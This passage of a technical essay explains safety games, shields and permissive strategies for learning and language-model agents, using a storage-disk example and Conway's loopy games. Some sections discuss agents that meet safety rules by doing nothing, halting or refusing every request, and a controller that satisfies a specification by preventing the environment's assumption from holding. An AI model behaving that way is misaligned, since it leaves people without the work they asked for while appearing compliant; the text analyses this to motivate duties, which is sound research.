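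More generally, let C be the capacity, u the most the environment can add in a round, and r the most the agent can archive. If r is less than u, every state is lost. If r is at least u, the agent is safe as long as it leaves at most C − u units on the disk. This requires C to be at least u, because otherwise a single delivery can overflow an empty disk.

Where no safe action exists, no controller can guarantee safety. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement if possible. For the slow agent, the operator could instead limit the inflow. If the environment may add at most 1 unit per round, E3 is the only state that is already lost before an overflow happens.

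### The strategy that forbids the least

An agent could also keep the disk safe by archiving as much as possible on every turn. From E0 the level then rises to at most 2 and always returns to 0, so play stays within the states E0, A0, A1 and A2. Bloem and colleagues call such a set a *winning area* because it contains the starting state and no bad states, and the agent can always keep play inside it. Any winning area is enough to prove that the agent is safe, and the safe region is the largest one.

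Archiving everything may be wasteful, though, because archived data may be slower to read or each transfer may cost money. A designer who wants to leave such decisions open needs a strategy that gives the agent several actions to choose from. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), therefore defines a strategy as a rule that gives a set of allowed actions. A winning strategy is *maximally permissive* if it allows every play that any winning strategy allows.

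In a safety game that the agent can win, this strategy allows exactly those actions that lead to a state in the safe region. For the storage agent, these are the actions in the last column of the first table. The argument has two parts:

- The strategy wins, because play never leaves the safe region and every agent state there has at least one allowed action.
- No winning strategy can allow anything more. If it allowed a move into the attractor, the environment could force a bad state from there.

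Any two maximally permissive strategies therefore allow the same plays, because each must allow every play of the other. Such a strategy needs no memory, because whether an action is safe depends only on the state it leads to. At A2, for instance, archiving nothing is unsafe whether the level has been low for a year or has just fallen from 3. According to Cano Córdoba, the computation needed to find the strategy is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

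Liveness properties generally have no such strategy. In an example from the thesis, an agent can choose between actions a and b at every step, and the specification requires it to choose a at least once. The agent can choose b any finite number of times before choosing a and still meet the specification. A strategy that allows all of these plays must allow b after any number of earlier b's, so it also allows the agent to choose b forever. Any rule that prevents this must force the agent to choose a at some step, which excludes valid plays in which it would have chosen a one step later. For a safety property, there is a last moment at which the agent can still avoid the violation, so a rule doesn't have to restrict the agent before then.

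### Turning the strategy into a shield

A maximally permissive strategy leaves the choice among safe actions to something else. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a *shield* to a system to enforce safety properties while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. The learning agent tries to maximize its reward, and the shield always keeps it in the safe region, even early in training when its choices are still poor.

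They describe two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose the storage agent is at A2 and has learned that transfers are expensive. A preemptive shield would offer it the choice of archiving 1 or 2 units. If the agent chose to archive nothing, a post-posed shield would archive 1 or 2 units instead.

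Either replacement is safe. Cano Córdoba proves that a post-posed shield interferes as little as any correct shield can if it allows every action the maximally permissive strategy allows and replaces any other action by following any winning strategy. Könighofer and colleagues suggest picking a replacement close to the agent's own choice, which here means archiving 1 unit. They also recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. Otherwise the agent would learn that archiving nothing at A2 leads to a level of 1.

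A shield that interferes as little as possible still blocks some actions that would have done no harm. If the agent archives nothing at A2 and the environment then adds nothing, the disk doesn't overflow. Cano Córdoba notes that under an older definition of minimal interference, a shield should allow this play because it never visits a bad state. A shield can't follow that definition and remain correct, since it has to decide before the environment moves. To guarantee safety, it has to block an action if the worst reply would be unsafe, however unlikely that reply is.

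The 2025 survey includes a demonstration with two drones on a grid. One has to deliver packages without hitting a building or the other drone, and the shield's model assumes that the other drone is trying to collide with it. The survey compares agents trained with and without the shield, averaging the results over five runs. The shielded agent never had a collision, and it learned the task in much less time because the shield handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone, from the start. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it had many collisions before it learned to avoid them.

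Shields don't always speed up learning. According to Könighofer and colleagues, exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best behaviour. But if the shield's rules stay fixed, an algorithm that would converge without the shield still converges with it, because the shield and the environment together form a new environment for the agent.

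The guarantee holds only if the model allows for everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues do not require a complete model, but even a simplified model of the disk must include the largest possible delivery. If 3 units arrive one day, the shield's calculation no longer applies. An agent that has left 1 unit on the disk, as the shield permits, will overflow, while one that had emptied the disk would not. A maximally permissive strategy allows every action that is safe in the model, including those that leave no room for error. A designer who doubts the model should therefore build in a margin, for example by assuming larger deliveries or a smaller disk.

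### The same problem as a loopy game

We can turn the storage game into one of Conway's games, where a player loses by having no move. We make the agent Left and the environment Right, and delete all the agent's moves from A4 and A5. Each bad state is then a position where the agent must move and cannot. In the real system, the agent could still archive something after an overflow, but that would not undo the loss. If a safety game has a bad state where it is the environment's turn, we can replace the moves there with a single move to a new agent position that has no moves.

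Suppose also that the environment always has a move, as it does here because it can add 0 units, and that the agent has a move in every state that isn't bad. Count endless play as a draw. There are then only two ways for a play to go:

- It enters a bad state. The agent has no move there and loses.
- It never enters a bad state. Neither player ever runs out of moves, so the play is endless and counts as a draw.

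The agent can never win this free game, because the environment never gets stuck. Its non-losing strategies are therefore the ones that keep play out of the bad states, and these are the same strategies that win the safety game.

The algorithms also match. When Fraenkel and Perl's marking procedure runs on the translated game, it can mark only the bad states at first. After that, only agent positions become "lost" and only environment positions become "won". The marks therefore spread by the two rules for the attractor, and the positions that stay unmarked, the draws, are the safe region.

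Honsell and Lenisa prove that in free games, the player who starts has a winning strategy exactly when the opponent has no non-losing strategy as the second player. In the storage game the environment starts, so either it can force an overflow or the agent can survive forever. The result also holds for games with infinitely many positions, but there it doesn't come with an algorithm.

Conversely, one can turn any free game on a finite board into a safety game for a player who only wants to survive. The bad states are the positions where that player is to move and cannot. Where the opponent is stuck, one adds a pass that both players repeat forever, so that play never stops. The safety game does not distinguish a win from a draw. If the hounds were the agent in the free version of Hare and Hounds, they would succeed by moving from side to side forever, even in a position where they could trap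 the hare.

For a player who only needs to avoid losing a single game, it doesn't matter whether endless play counts as a draw or a win. It does matter in Conway's theory, which compares two games by playing them side by side, with the roles swapped in one. The swap turns a win for Left into a win for Right but leaves a draw unchanged.

Honsell and Lenisa give an example of what can go wrong. Take the game c again, where both players can move forever, and let c₁ = ({c₁}, {0}), where Left can move forever but Right can move to 0 and leave Left stuck. If endless play is a draw, then:

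- Left, moving second, survives c.
- Left, moving second, survives c₁ next to c with the roles swapped, because there is always a move in c.
- Left, moving second, loses c₁ alone, because Right moves to 0.

So c is at least as good as 0, and c₁ is at least as good as c, yet c₁ is not at least as good as 0. The comparison is not transitive here because Left never runs out of moves in c.

If endless play in c counts as a win for Left, it counts as a win for Right after the roles are swapped. Right can then move from c₁ to 0, and Left has to play forever in the other game and loses, so the false comparison between c₁ and c disappears. Anyone who translates a safety game into a loopy game and wants to combine it with others must therefore record which player wins endless play.

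### The cost of starting from a formula

The storage game has few enough states that we can draw its graph. Engineers usually start with a description of the system and a list of requirements, and a program has to build the graph from these. The attractor algorithm still runs in time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph may be enormous.

A hundred disks like the one above have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, combinations of levels from 0 to 3, but 200 bits can record any one of them. In general, n bits can describe up to 2ⁿ states. Bloem and colleagues report that deciding whether the agent can win is EXPTIME-complete when the input is a compact description of this kind. This means that the problem can be solved in exponential time, and that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

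Requirements are often written in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The disk's requirement is G(level ≤ 3), which concerns one moment at a time, but other safety properties concern several moments. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. A controller can't check this from the valve's current position alone, so the state must also include how long the valve has been open.

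To supply this information, a program translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads the events of a play and enters a bad state when the play violates the formula. The game graph then combines the states of this automaton with those of the environment. A strategy for the combined game needs only the current state, which includes whatever the automaton has to record about earlier events.

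For LTL in general, the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the formula's length n. It can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 2¹⁰²⁴ at n = 10. This bound covers all of LTL, including liveness properties, and many practical formulas are far easier.

*Synthesis of Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner, 2016) covers several ways to reduce the computation required, including restricted logics such as GR(1) and *bounded synthesis*. A bound can replace "eventually" with "within k steps", which turns a liveness property into a safety property, as Lamport observed about deadlines. A controller that meets the deadline also meets the original requirement. If no controller exists for a given k, one may still exist for a larger k.

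Another approach is to represent sets of states by logical formulas instead of listing the states. For 16-bit numbers, for example, the formula "the last bit is 0" stands for all 32,768 even numbers. Most earlier tools stored such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which can grow very large. Bloem and colleagues instead used solvers that search for values that make a formula true. Several of their methods run in parallel were about ten times faster than a simple tool based on decision diagrams, and produced circuits about a hundred times smaller. This combination was also competitive with a highly optimised tool based on decision diagrams.

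A program may find a winning strategy that is too large to store as a table with a line for every state. Geeraerts and colleagues prove that finding the smallest safe table, with blanks where the choice doesn't matter, is NP-complete even when the graph is given in full. They illustrate a way around this with a game in which two players take turns putting 1 or 2 balls into an urn, and whoever puts in the eighth and last ball loses. The agent wins by always leaving the urn with a number of balls that has remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each number.

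Their general method is to find an order among the states in which a strategy for a harder state also works in easier ones. The disk's states have such an order, since a lower level is never worse for the agent. At A3, the hardest safe state, the agent has to bring the level down to 1, and the same target works at every lower level.

Leaving out features that don't affect safety also helps with shields. In the drone example, these features include the temperature and the package's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

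## Games with a pass move: when doing nothing avoids every loss

The storage agent has to keep archiving to prevent an overflow. In some other games, a player can avoid every loss by doing nothing.

Suppose the fox in Fox and Geese has slipped past the geese. The geese soon run out of moves, while the fox can wander about the board forever. Siegel points out that her exact square no longer matters, because Right will always have a move. The position is equal to a game called **off**, in which Right can pass forever and Left has no move. Its mirror image is **on**, in which Left can pass forever:

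on = ({on}, {})  off = ({}, {off})

Left loses **off** even with spare moves in another game. If Left has a thousand of them, Right passes a thousand times in **off**, and then Left cannot move.

In games that must end, a game and its mirror image played side by side always equal 0, where whoever starts loses. But when **on** and **off** are side by side, Left can always pass in one and Right in the other, so play never ends. Siegel calls this sum **dud**, for "deathless universal draw":

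dud = on + off = ({dud}, {dud})

This game, dud, is the game c from the first section. For every game G, dud + G = dud. Two games are equal if replacing one with the other never changes the result, whatever other games are played alongside them. To check the equality, let K be any third game.

1. In dud + G + K, both players always have a move, because they can pass in **dud**.
2. A player loses only by having no move in any of the games. Neither player can lose, so the result is a draw whoever starts.
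3. The same argument shows that dud + K is a draw.

It makes no difference whether Left was about to win or lose G. If only Left can pass, so that **on** is added to G, Left cannot lose but Right still can.

The result depends on counting endless play as a draw. If endless play counts as a win for Left, **dud** is as good for Left as **on**, and no game is better. If it counts as a win for Right, **dud** is as bad for Left as **off**. These two values are the sides of **dud**, written **dud** = **on** & **off**, and they are as far apart as possible.

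### An objective that an idle agent can meet

In a safety game, the agent's only objective is to stay out of bad states. If it can stop at any time, and nothing bad can happen after it stops, it can meet that objective by stopping immediately. For example, a customer-support agent can avoid ever showing one customer's data to another by never opening a message.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a version of this for language-model agents. They put a filter between the agent and its tools and calculate an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm during a task. One of the agent's actions, HALT, hands control to a human. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT always leads to a safe state that the system never leaves.

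A filter D gives a set D(s) of permitted actions for each state s. If the starting state is not already unsafe, the filter with D(s) = {HALT} for every s has a certified risk of 0, because the agent can only halt and halting is safe by assumption. This filter therefore meets any risk limit ε ≥ 0.

Baheri and Wei call this filter "safe and useless". They use the proposition to show that a filter that meets the limit always exists, and their procedure then looks for one that forbids as little as possible. Even that doesn't make every agent useful. In one of their tests, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters always began with a forbidden command and halted safely, and it never completed the task.

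Training can also produce agents that are safe but achieve little. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. Two standard methods that build the safety limit into training kept the oxygen above zero in every episode, but their agents earned a reward of about 20 in training, compared with at least 224 for agents that used a shield.

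### When the environment can force the loss

The storage agent can't rely on passing to avoid a loss. If it archives nothing and the environment adds 2 units per round, the level reaches 4 and the disk overflows on the environment's second move. If the environment adds only 1 unit per round, the disk overflows on the environment's fourth move.

We can check that no starting level helps by deleting all the agent's moves except archiving nothing and recomputing the attractor. E2 and E3 join it at step 1, A2 and A3 at step 2, E0 and E1 at step 3, and A0 and A1 at step 4, so every state is lost. In general, an agent can survive by passing forever only if the environment's moves alone can never lead to a bad state.

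The argument about **dud** doesn't apply here. In **dud** + G, a player loses only by having no move, so a player who can always pass never loses, whatever happens in G. Here the agent loses if the disk overflows, which can happen while it is passing, and another pass does not undo the loss.

Whether doing nothing is safe therefore depends on whether the danger stops when the agent does. Files that an agent was editing normally stay as they are after it stops, but a disk can still fill up because data keep arriving.

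If the storage agent has a valve, it can decide at the end of each turn whether the intake will be open or closed in the next round. While the intake is closed, the environment cannot add any units. The agent can therefore avoid an overflow forever by closing the intake on its first turn and leaving it closed. Even the slow agent from the previous section, which can archive only 1 unit per turn, can survive this way. However, the disk is then of little use because it accepts no new data.

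### Adding a recurring duty

One way to fix this is to require the agent to do some work as well as stay safe. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) does this for systems of language-model agents. It requires that every user request eventually gets a response, in addition to safety properties such as not investing a client's money before calculating the risk. For the disk, we can require the intake to be open infinitely often.

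This is a *Büchi objective*, which *Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) defines as a requirement that play visit a given set B of states infinitely often. Here B contains the environment's states with an open intake. To include the safety requirement, we put every bad state outside B and make it impossible to leave. A play that visits B infinitely often therefore never overflows.

The attractor calculation from the storage game now has to run repeatedly:

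1. Find all the states from which the agent can force a visit to B.
2. From every other state, the environment can keep play out of B forever. Remove those states, along with every state from which the environment can force play into one of them.
3. Repeat with the remaining states until there is nothing left to remove.

Each round takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and every round except the last removes at least one state. So the total time is at most proportional to the number of states times the size of the graph.

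On the disk with a valve, the normal agent wins by leaving at most 1 unit on the disk each turn and keeping the intake open. The slow agent wins by closing the intake whenever more than 1 unit would be left and reopening it once the level has dropped. The idle agent, which can't archive at all, loses under the duty because after a delivery of 2 units it can never safely reopen the intake.

This requirement is still weak, because an agent could satisfy it by opening the intake after 10 rounds, then after another 100, then after another 1,000, and so on. The requirement from Allegrini and colleagues has a different weakness. An agent could satisfy it by refusing every request, since a refusal counts as a response.

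### Why the duty costs the most permissive strategy

With the duty added, the disk no longer has a maximally permissive strategy. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove in *Permissive strategies* that essentially only safety games have one. If any other game has such a strategy, the strategy is to stay among the states from which the agent can win, and the game is equivalent to a safety game.

The proof generalises the previous section's argument about an agent that must choose an action at least once. On the disk, a maximally permissive strategy would have to allow every finite delay in opening the intake, so it would also allow the play P in which the intake stays closed forever. P never leaves the states from which the agent can win, but it violates the duty.

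The exception is a game with no play like P. If the valve reopened by itself after every closure, any agent that avoided an overflow would also fulfil the duty, so the duty would add no further constraint. The maximally permissive strategy would still exist.

Bernet and colleagues instead offer a strategy that allows everything any *memoryless* winning strategy allows. For a Büchi objective, their method amounts to a deadline for returning to B. A counter records how many states play has passed through since it last visited B, and the agent loses if the count exceeds the number of states outside B. A memoryless winning strategy can never exceed this limit, because play would have to pass through some state twice without visiting B, and the environment could then repeat that loop forever.

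The disk has eight safe states outside B, namely the agent's states A0 to A3 and the environment's four states with a closed intake. If the intake stays closed for k rounds in a row, play passes through 2k + 1 of these states before the intake is open again. This can't exceed eight, so the agent may close the intake for at most three rounds in a row. The agent has to keep count of the closed rounds, and the strategy rules out some harmless plays, such as a single four-round closure for maintenance.

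Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, instead use *strategy templates*, which describe infinitely many winning strategies through a few local rules. A template can forbid a move or allow it only finitely often. It can also require the agent to keep using at least one move from a group as long as it keeps reaching the states where those moves are available. For the disk, a rule of this last kind requires the agent to keep opening the intake as long as it keeps getting chances to do so.

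The shield works with agents that choose their actions at random according to learned probabilities. It counts c, the number of opportunities the agent has missed since it last opened the intake, and adds γc to the probability of opening, where γ sets how strongly the shield interferes. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

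For example, suppose the agent would open the intake with probability 0.1 and close it with probability 0.9. Let γ = 0.2 and θ = 0.05. After c missed chances, the probability of closing is 0.9/(1 + 0.2c). It falls to 0.45 after five missed chances and to 0.05 after 85. At that point the shield removes the option to close, and the agent has to open the intake.

With a smaller γ, the shield interferes less but may wait longer before enforcing the duty. Anand and colleagues prove that with γ and θ small enough, any stretch of behaviour of a given length that is compatible with the specification stays almost as likely as it was without the shield. This works because the duty has no deadline, so the shield can always delay enforcing it. An operator can also raise γ while the system runs, for instance when a robot urgently needs to reach its charging station.

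Templates can also leave out winning strategies. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026), which deals with games where both players move at once, gives an example in a Büchi game with three states.

### Assuming that the environment cooperates

Some duties are impossible to fulfil in a hostile environment. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that has to run when the water is high but must stay off when there is methane, because the pump could cause an explosion. They add the duty that high water must always clear eventually. No controller can guarantee this, since the methane might never go away.

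They fix this by assuming that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. Two steps are enough because, in their model, the water is no longer high after the pump has run for two steps in a row. The specification now has the form "if the environment keeps meeting its assumptions, the agent keeps meeting its goals", which is typical of GR(1), the restricted logic mentioned in the previous section.

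An agent may be able to satisfy such a specification by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) points out that "A implies G" is true whenever A is false, so a controller that makes the assumption A fail counts as correct. Suppose the storage agent must archive data infinitely often, provided that new data arrive infinitely often. If the agent stays idle and keeps the intake closed, no data arrive, and it satisfies the requirement without archiving anything.

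To rule this out, the 2019 work gives a method for finding winning strategies that don't prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. The environment then has to cooperate only as long as the agent lets it. The computation is feasible, since it takes time quadratic in the size of the game.

A false assumption is harder to deal with. The original rules for the mine pump assumed that high water and methane never occur together. A fixed controller built on this assumption followed all the rules in training but failed in every test once the two occurred together. Georgescu and colleagues' shield detects such a violation and revises the rules, here by allowing the pump to run only when there is no methane. With this shield, the learning agent followed the revised rules throughout the tests.

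However, that shield only blocks actions after which the recurring duty might become impossible. It doesn't make the agent fulfil the duty. A shield of this kind would let the storage agent keep the intake closed forever, because the agent could always open it later.

### Letting another objective choose among safe actions

The remaining repair keeps "never enter a bad state" and adds a separate objective that gives the agent a reason to work. The shields that Könighofer and colleagues survey normally do this, with the learning agent's reward as the added objective. The designer keeps the maximally permissive memoryless strategy because the safety game hasn't changed.

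If the storage agent earns a point for every unit it accepts, it has a reason to open the intake, because keeping it closed forever earns nothing. But this reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept data. If it also loses 2 points for every unit it archives, the best long-run policy is to stop accepting data, and the shield will allow that.

In the mine pump tests, a fixed controller built from the revised rules always followed them and had an average reward of −1,018. The learning agent behind the adaptive shield also always followed them, but earned a higher average reward of −765 because it could choose when to pump within the limits. An agent without a shield averaged −672 but broke the rules.

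### A walking robot with safety rules and duties

Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, a study from 2026, put safety rules and duties into one shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A person or a planning model gives a command in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates it into 17 bits that specify the robot's gait, its speed from 0 to 15, and whether it should turn, crouch or jump. The shield checks this action against the terrain and other conditions, and replaces it if necessary. Their examples of rules for the robot include:

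- **Safety:** on slippery ground, the speed is at most 3.
- **Safety:** on steep slopes, the robot does not gallop.
- **Safety:** when the battery is low, the robot does not jump.
- **Liveness:** after a disturbance, the robot eventually changes to a walk.
- **Liveness:** after a speed above 10, the robot eventually slows to 5 or less.

The shield has a memory, so it can track whether the robot still has to recover from something. Rodríguez and Sánchez tested it on four versions of the robot, with 120 scenarios for each. Each scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time.

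| Source of commands | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Checking an action took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available for each step. The shield didn't achieve these results by stopping the robot, which still moved at an average speed of 7.1 in a separate test with vague or nonsensical commands, compared with 11.0 without the shield.

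The zero violation counts are stronger evidence for the safety rules than for the duties. Rodríguez and Sánchez attribute some of the violations to a lack of recovery after instability, but a 20-second run cannot violate a duty to recover "eventually" unless the duty has a deadline. The evidence for the duties comes from the method that constructs the shield, which guarantees that the shield satisfies the whole specification.

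The robot can also satisfy all five rules forever without going anywhere, by staying in its walking gait at speed 0 and never jumping. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave goals such as completing a task to the person or the planning model, because such goals are not natural to express as rules of this kind.

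## Two games at once: whether safe strategies combine

An always-on agent usually has several things to keep safe at once. Its designer would like to find a safe strategy for each one separately and then use the strategies together. Combinatorial game theory has a precise version of this problem, since much of Conway's theory is about games played side by side.

In the *disjunctive sum* x + y, the player to move makes a move in one of the two games and leaves the other unchanged. Left can move to any position xᴸ + y or x + yᴸ, and Right to any position xᴿ + y or x + yᴿ. A player loses only when they have no move in either game. Honsell and Lenisa give the example of two chessboards, where players choose a board each turn. The players alternate overall, but one may move several times in a row on the same board if the other player moves on the other board.

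### Replying in the same game

If Left can survive each of x and y separately when moving second, then Left can also survive x + y when moving second. Whenever Right moves in one of the games, Left replies in that game, using the strategy for it. Within each game, Right starts and the turns alternate, so Left only meets positions that the strategy covers.

A player who moves first has no such guarantee. In the game \*1 = ({0}, {0}), whoever starts moves to 0 and wins. In \*1 + \*1, the first player moves one copy to 0, the second player moves the other to 0, and the first player has no move left and loses.

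Knowing who wins each game isn't enough to work out who wins the sum. The first player also wins \*2 = ({0, \*1}, {0, \*1}). But the first player wins \*1 + \*2, unlike \*1 + \*1, by moving from \*2 to \*1, so that the opponent has to start \*1 + \*1.

Left's safe strategies combine when only one of the games requires Left to move first. If Left survives x when moving first and y when moving second, Left can survive x + y by starting with a move in x and then answering each of Right's moves in the same game.

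### Smith's theorem

For impartial games, where both players have the same moves, one can calculate the result of a sum. In a Nim heap of n objects, written \*n, a player may take any number of objects. Every impartial game that must end is equivalent to one such heap. The heap's size is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the heap size of any position the player can move to. Two heaps are added by writing their sizes in binary and adding without carrying, so \*1 + \*3 is equivalent to \*2. The second player wins exactly when the total is 0.

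Some loopy positions are also equivalent to heaps. In an example from Siegel, a player can move from a position γ to 0, \*1 or δ, and from δ to \*2 or into an endless loop. The position γ is equivalent to \*2, because whenever one player moves to δ, the other can move to \*2. But δ isn't equivalent to any heap, since the player to move can always draw by entering the loop.

Let ∞(K) be a position that is not equivalent to a heap, where K is the set of heap sizes that a player can reach from it in one move. In the example, δ is ∞(2). Smith's theorem covers all sums that include such positions:

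- ∞(K) + \*n is a win for the player to move if n is in K, and a draw otherwise.
- A sum with two or more parts of the form ∞(K) is always a draw.

To see why, we can use Honsell and Lenisa's standard version of ∞(K). It has a move to \*k for each k in K, and a move to the game c, where both players can pass forever.

If n is in K, the player to move moves to \*n + \*n and then wins by copying the opponent. If n is not in K, the player can draw by moving to c, but cannot win. Moving to \*k leaves two unequal heaps, which the opponent wins. Moving in the heap leaves ∞(K) in place, so the opponent can at least draw by moving to c. If both parts have the form ∞(K), a player who turns one into a heap leaves the opponent free to move to c in the other.

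The player to move therefore never loses a sum that has at least one part of this form. That player can lose, as in \*1 + \*1, only if every part is equivalent to a heap. However, adding a second loopy part can turn a win into a draw. The first player wins ∞(0) alone by moving to 0, but ∞(0) + ∞(0) is a draw.

Honsell and Lenisa apply the theory to Traffic Jam, a game in which players drive vehicles from town to town on a map, and a player who cannot move loses. A single vehicle in a town with value ∞(1, 2) gives a draw. Adding a second vehicle in a town with value 2 lets the player to move win, but adding it in a town with value ∞(2) instead leaves the game a draw.

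Smith's theorem applies only if all the games in the sum are impartial. Siegel gives two games that both have the value ∞(0):

α = ({0, c}, {0, c})  β = ({0, α}, {0, α})

α and β have the same outcome when any impartial game is added to both, but not when the game 1, a single free move for Left, is added. If Right starts in α + 1, he can draw by moving from α to c. Left wins β + 1 no matter who starts, because if Right moves from β to α, Left moves from α to 0 and still has the free move.

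### How two safe strategies can block each other

Another way to combine strategies is to link them through a game they share. Conway's order on games depends on this. If Left can survive x − y and y − z when moving second, one would expect that Left can also survive x − z, by keeping private copies of −y and y as in the Swivel Chair Theorem.

With endless play counted as a draw, this can fail. As the section on the storage agent showed, Left, moving second, survives both c₁ − c and c but loses c₁ = ({c₁}, {0}). We can see what goes wrong by linking Left's strategies for c₁ − c and for c, and using them to play c₁ alone:

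1. Right moves from c₁ to 0. Left looks up the reply in the strategy for c₁ − c. The first game has no moves left, so the reply is a pass in −c.
2. Left copies this pass to the private board for c, as if Right had made it. The strategy for c replies with another pass in c.
3. Left copies that pass back to −c. The strategy for c₁ − c replies with a pass there, and play returns to step 2.

Both strategies always provide a reply, so neither loses its own game. But their replies alternate forever on the private boards and never produce a move in the real game, which Left has lost.

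Honsell and Lenisa call the shared game c the "pivot". The order is transitive again if the pivot must end. André Joyal had treated strategies in Conway's terminating games as arrows that can be joined end to end. Honsell and Lenisa point out that non-losing strategies in endless games can't be joined this way, because the result may lose. *Equivalences and Congruences on Infinite Conway Games* (2012) introduces "fair" strategies and pairs of strategies that extend Joyal's construction to endless games. The pairs lead to the same notion of equal games as the theory of loopy games in *Winning Ways*.

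The problem also occurs when logicians model a program as a player and its environment as the opponent. A strategy is *total* if it has a reply to every legal move. Clairambault (2010) explains in *Least and Greatest Fixpoints in Game Semantics* that two total strategies can combine into one that isn't total, because of "infinite chattering" in the hidden part of their interaction.

He solves this by naming a loser for every infinite play. As in the Swivel Chair Theorem, combining two winning strategies then cannot lead to endless play in the shared game.

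Conway's proof for stoppers, the games in which alternating play always ends, avoids the problem without declaring a loser. Suppose γ and δ are stoppers and Left, moving second, can survive γ − δ. The proof has to show that, for any loopy game α, if Left can survive δ + α, Left can also survive γ + α.

Left plays γ + α by keeping private copies of γ − δ and δ + α and following her strategies for them. While the replies from these strategies stay in δ and −δ, they form an alternating play of δ. Since δ is a stopper, this play must end, and the next reply must be in γ or α, so Left can play it in γ + α. The proof fails at this step for the game c because c is not a stopper.

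This part of the proof uses only the fact that δ is a stopper. Conway needs the same fact about γ to show that if Left can *win* δ + α, Left can also win γ + α. Left's winning strategy eventually brings δ + α to an end. No moves are then left in α, and play in γ must end too.

### Two storage disks

A combination of safety games is stricter than a disjunctive sum, in which a player who is stuck in one game can keep moving in another. An agent whose first disk has overflowed has already lost, even if it can still archive data from the second. A state of the combined game is therefore bad if either disk is above its capacity.

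Take two disks of capacity 3, both empty at the start. On each turn, the agent can archive up to 2 units from one disk of its choice. Suppose first that the environment adds up to 2 units per turn, all to one disk. The agent can then reply on the same disk, as the second player does in a disjunctive sum. This brings that disk back to at most 1 unit and leaves the other unchanged, so neither ever overflows.

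If the environment can add up to 2 units to both disks on the same turn, the agent loses from every state of the combined game. When both disks start empty, the environment first brings each to 2. The agent can empty only one, and the environment makes the other overflow by adding 2 more units on its second move. Starting with more data never helps the agent, so it loses from every other state too. The agent has a safe strategy for each disk alone, but following both would require it to archive from both disks on the same turn.

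There is also a case in between, where the environment may add up to 2 units per round in total and divide them between the disks. The table shows what the agent can safely leave on the disks at the end of its turn:

| The environment may add | Safe levels after the agent's turn |
|---|---|
| up to 2 units to one disk | at most 1 unit on each disk |
| up to 2 units in total, divided in any way | at most 1 unit on both disks together |
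| up to 2 units to each disk | none |

In the middle case, each disk alone is safe with 1 unit, but the agent loses if both have 1 unit. The environment adds 1 unit to each, bringing both to 2. The agent can reduce only one of them, and the environment then adds 2 units to the other.

Two correct shields can therefore allow a losing move when they are used together. Suppose the environment starts by adding 1 unit to each disk. A shield for either disk alone would let the agent skip archiving, because that disk is still at a safe level. A shield for the combined game would make the agent archive at least 1 unit.

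If the environment can add 2 units to each disk in each round, speeding up the agent to archive 4 units from one disk per turn is not enough, because the other disk would still overflow at the same moment as before. If each disk can also hold 4 units, the agent can survive by always emptying the fuller disk, which leaves one disk empty and at most 2 units in the other after each turn. An agent that can archive only 2 units per turn loses however large the disks are, because up to 4 units arrive in each round.

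Safe regions therefore have to be computed jointly unless there is a proof that the parts don't interfere. The joint computation grows quickly, since each extra disk multiplies the number of states.

### Assumptions and guarantees

With *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a designer can avoid building the whole combined game. The designer first proves that each component meets a guarantee as long as its surroundings meet an assumption. The designer then proves that the rest of the system satisfies each assumption.

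A single disk's level is guaranteed never to exceed 3, assuming that at most 2 units arrive per round and the agent is free to archive from that disk whenever the disk holds more than 1 unit. The agent can satisfy these assumptions for both disks if the environment fills only one disk per turn. If the environment fills both, the agent may need to archive from both on the same turn, so the proof fails.

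The reasoning becomes circular if two components rely on each other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to show when this is a problem. One program repeatedly copies y to x, and the other repeatedly copies x to y. Both variables start at 0.

- **Always 0:** The first program keeps x at 0 if y is always 0, and the second keeps y at 0 if x is always 0. When they run together, both variables do stay at 0.
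- **Eventually 1:** The first program makes x equal 1 at some point if y is ever 1, and the second does the same for y. When they run together, both variables still stay at 0, so neither guarantee holds.

In the first case, one program would have to change its variable first. It would then break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which contradicts what the designer has proved about it. The second case has no such moment. Abadi and Lamport call violations of the second kind "sins of omission". The same limit applies to circular reasoning about loopy games, which can prove survival but not a win.

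Abadi and Lamport point out that the formula "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" is too weak, because a component could break its guarantee first and still satisfy the formula if its surroundings broke the assumption later. They therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

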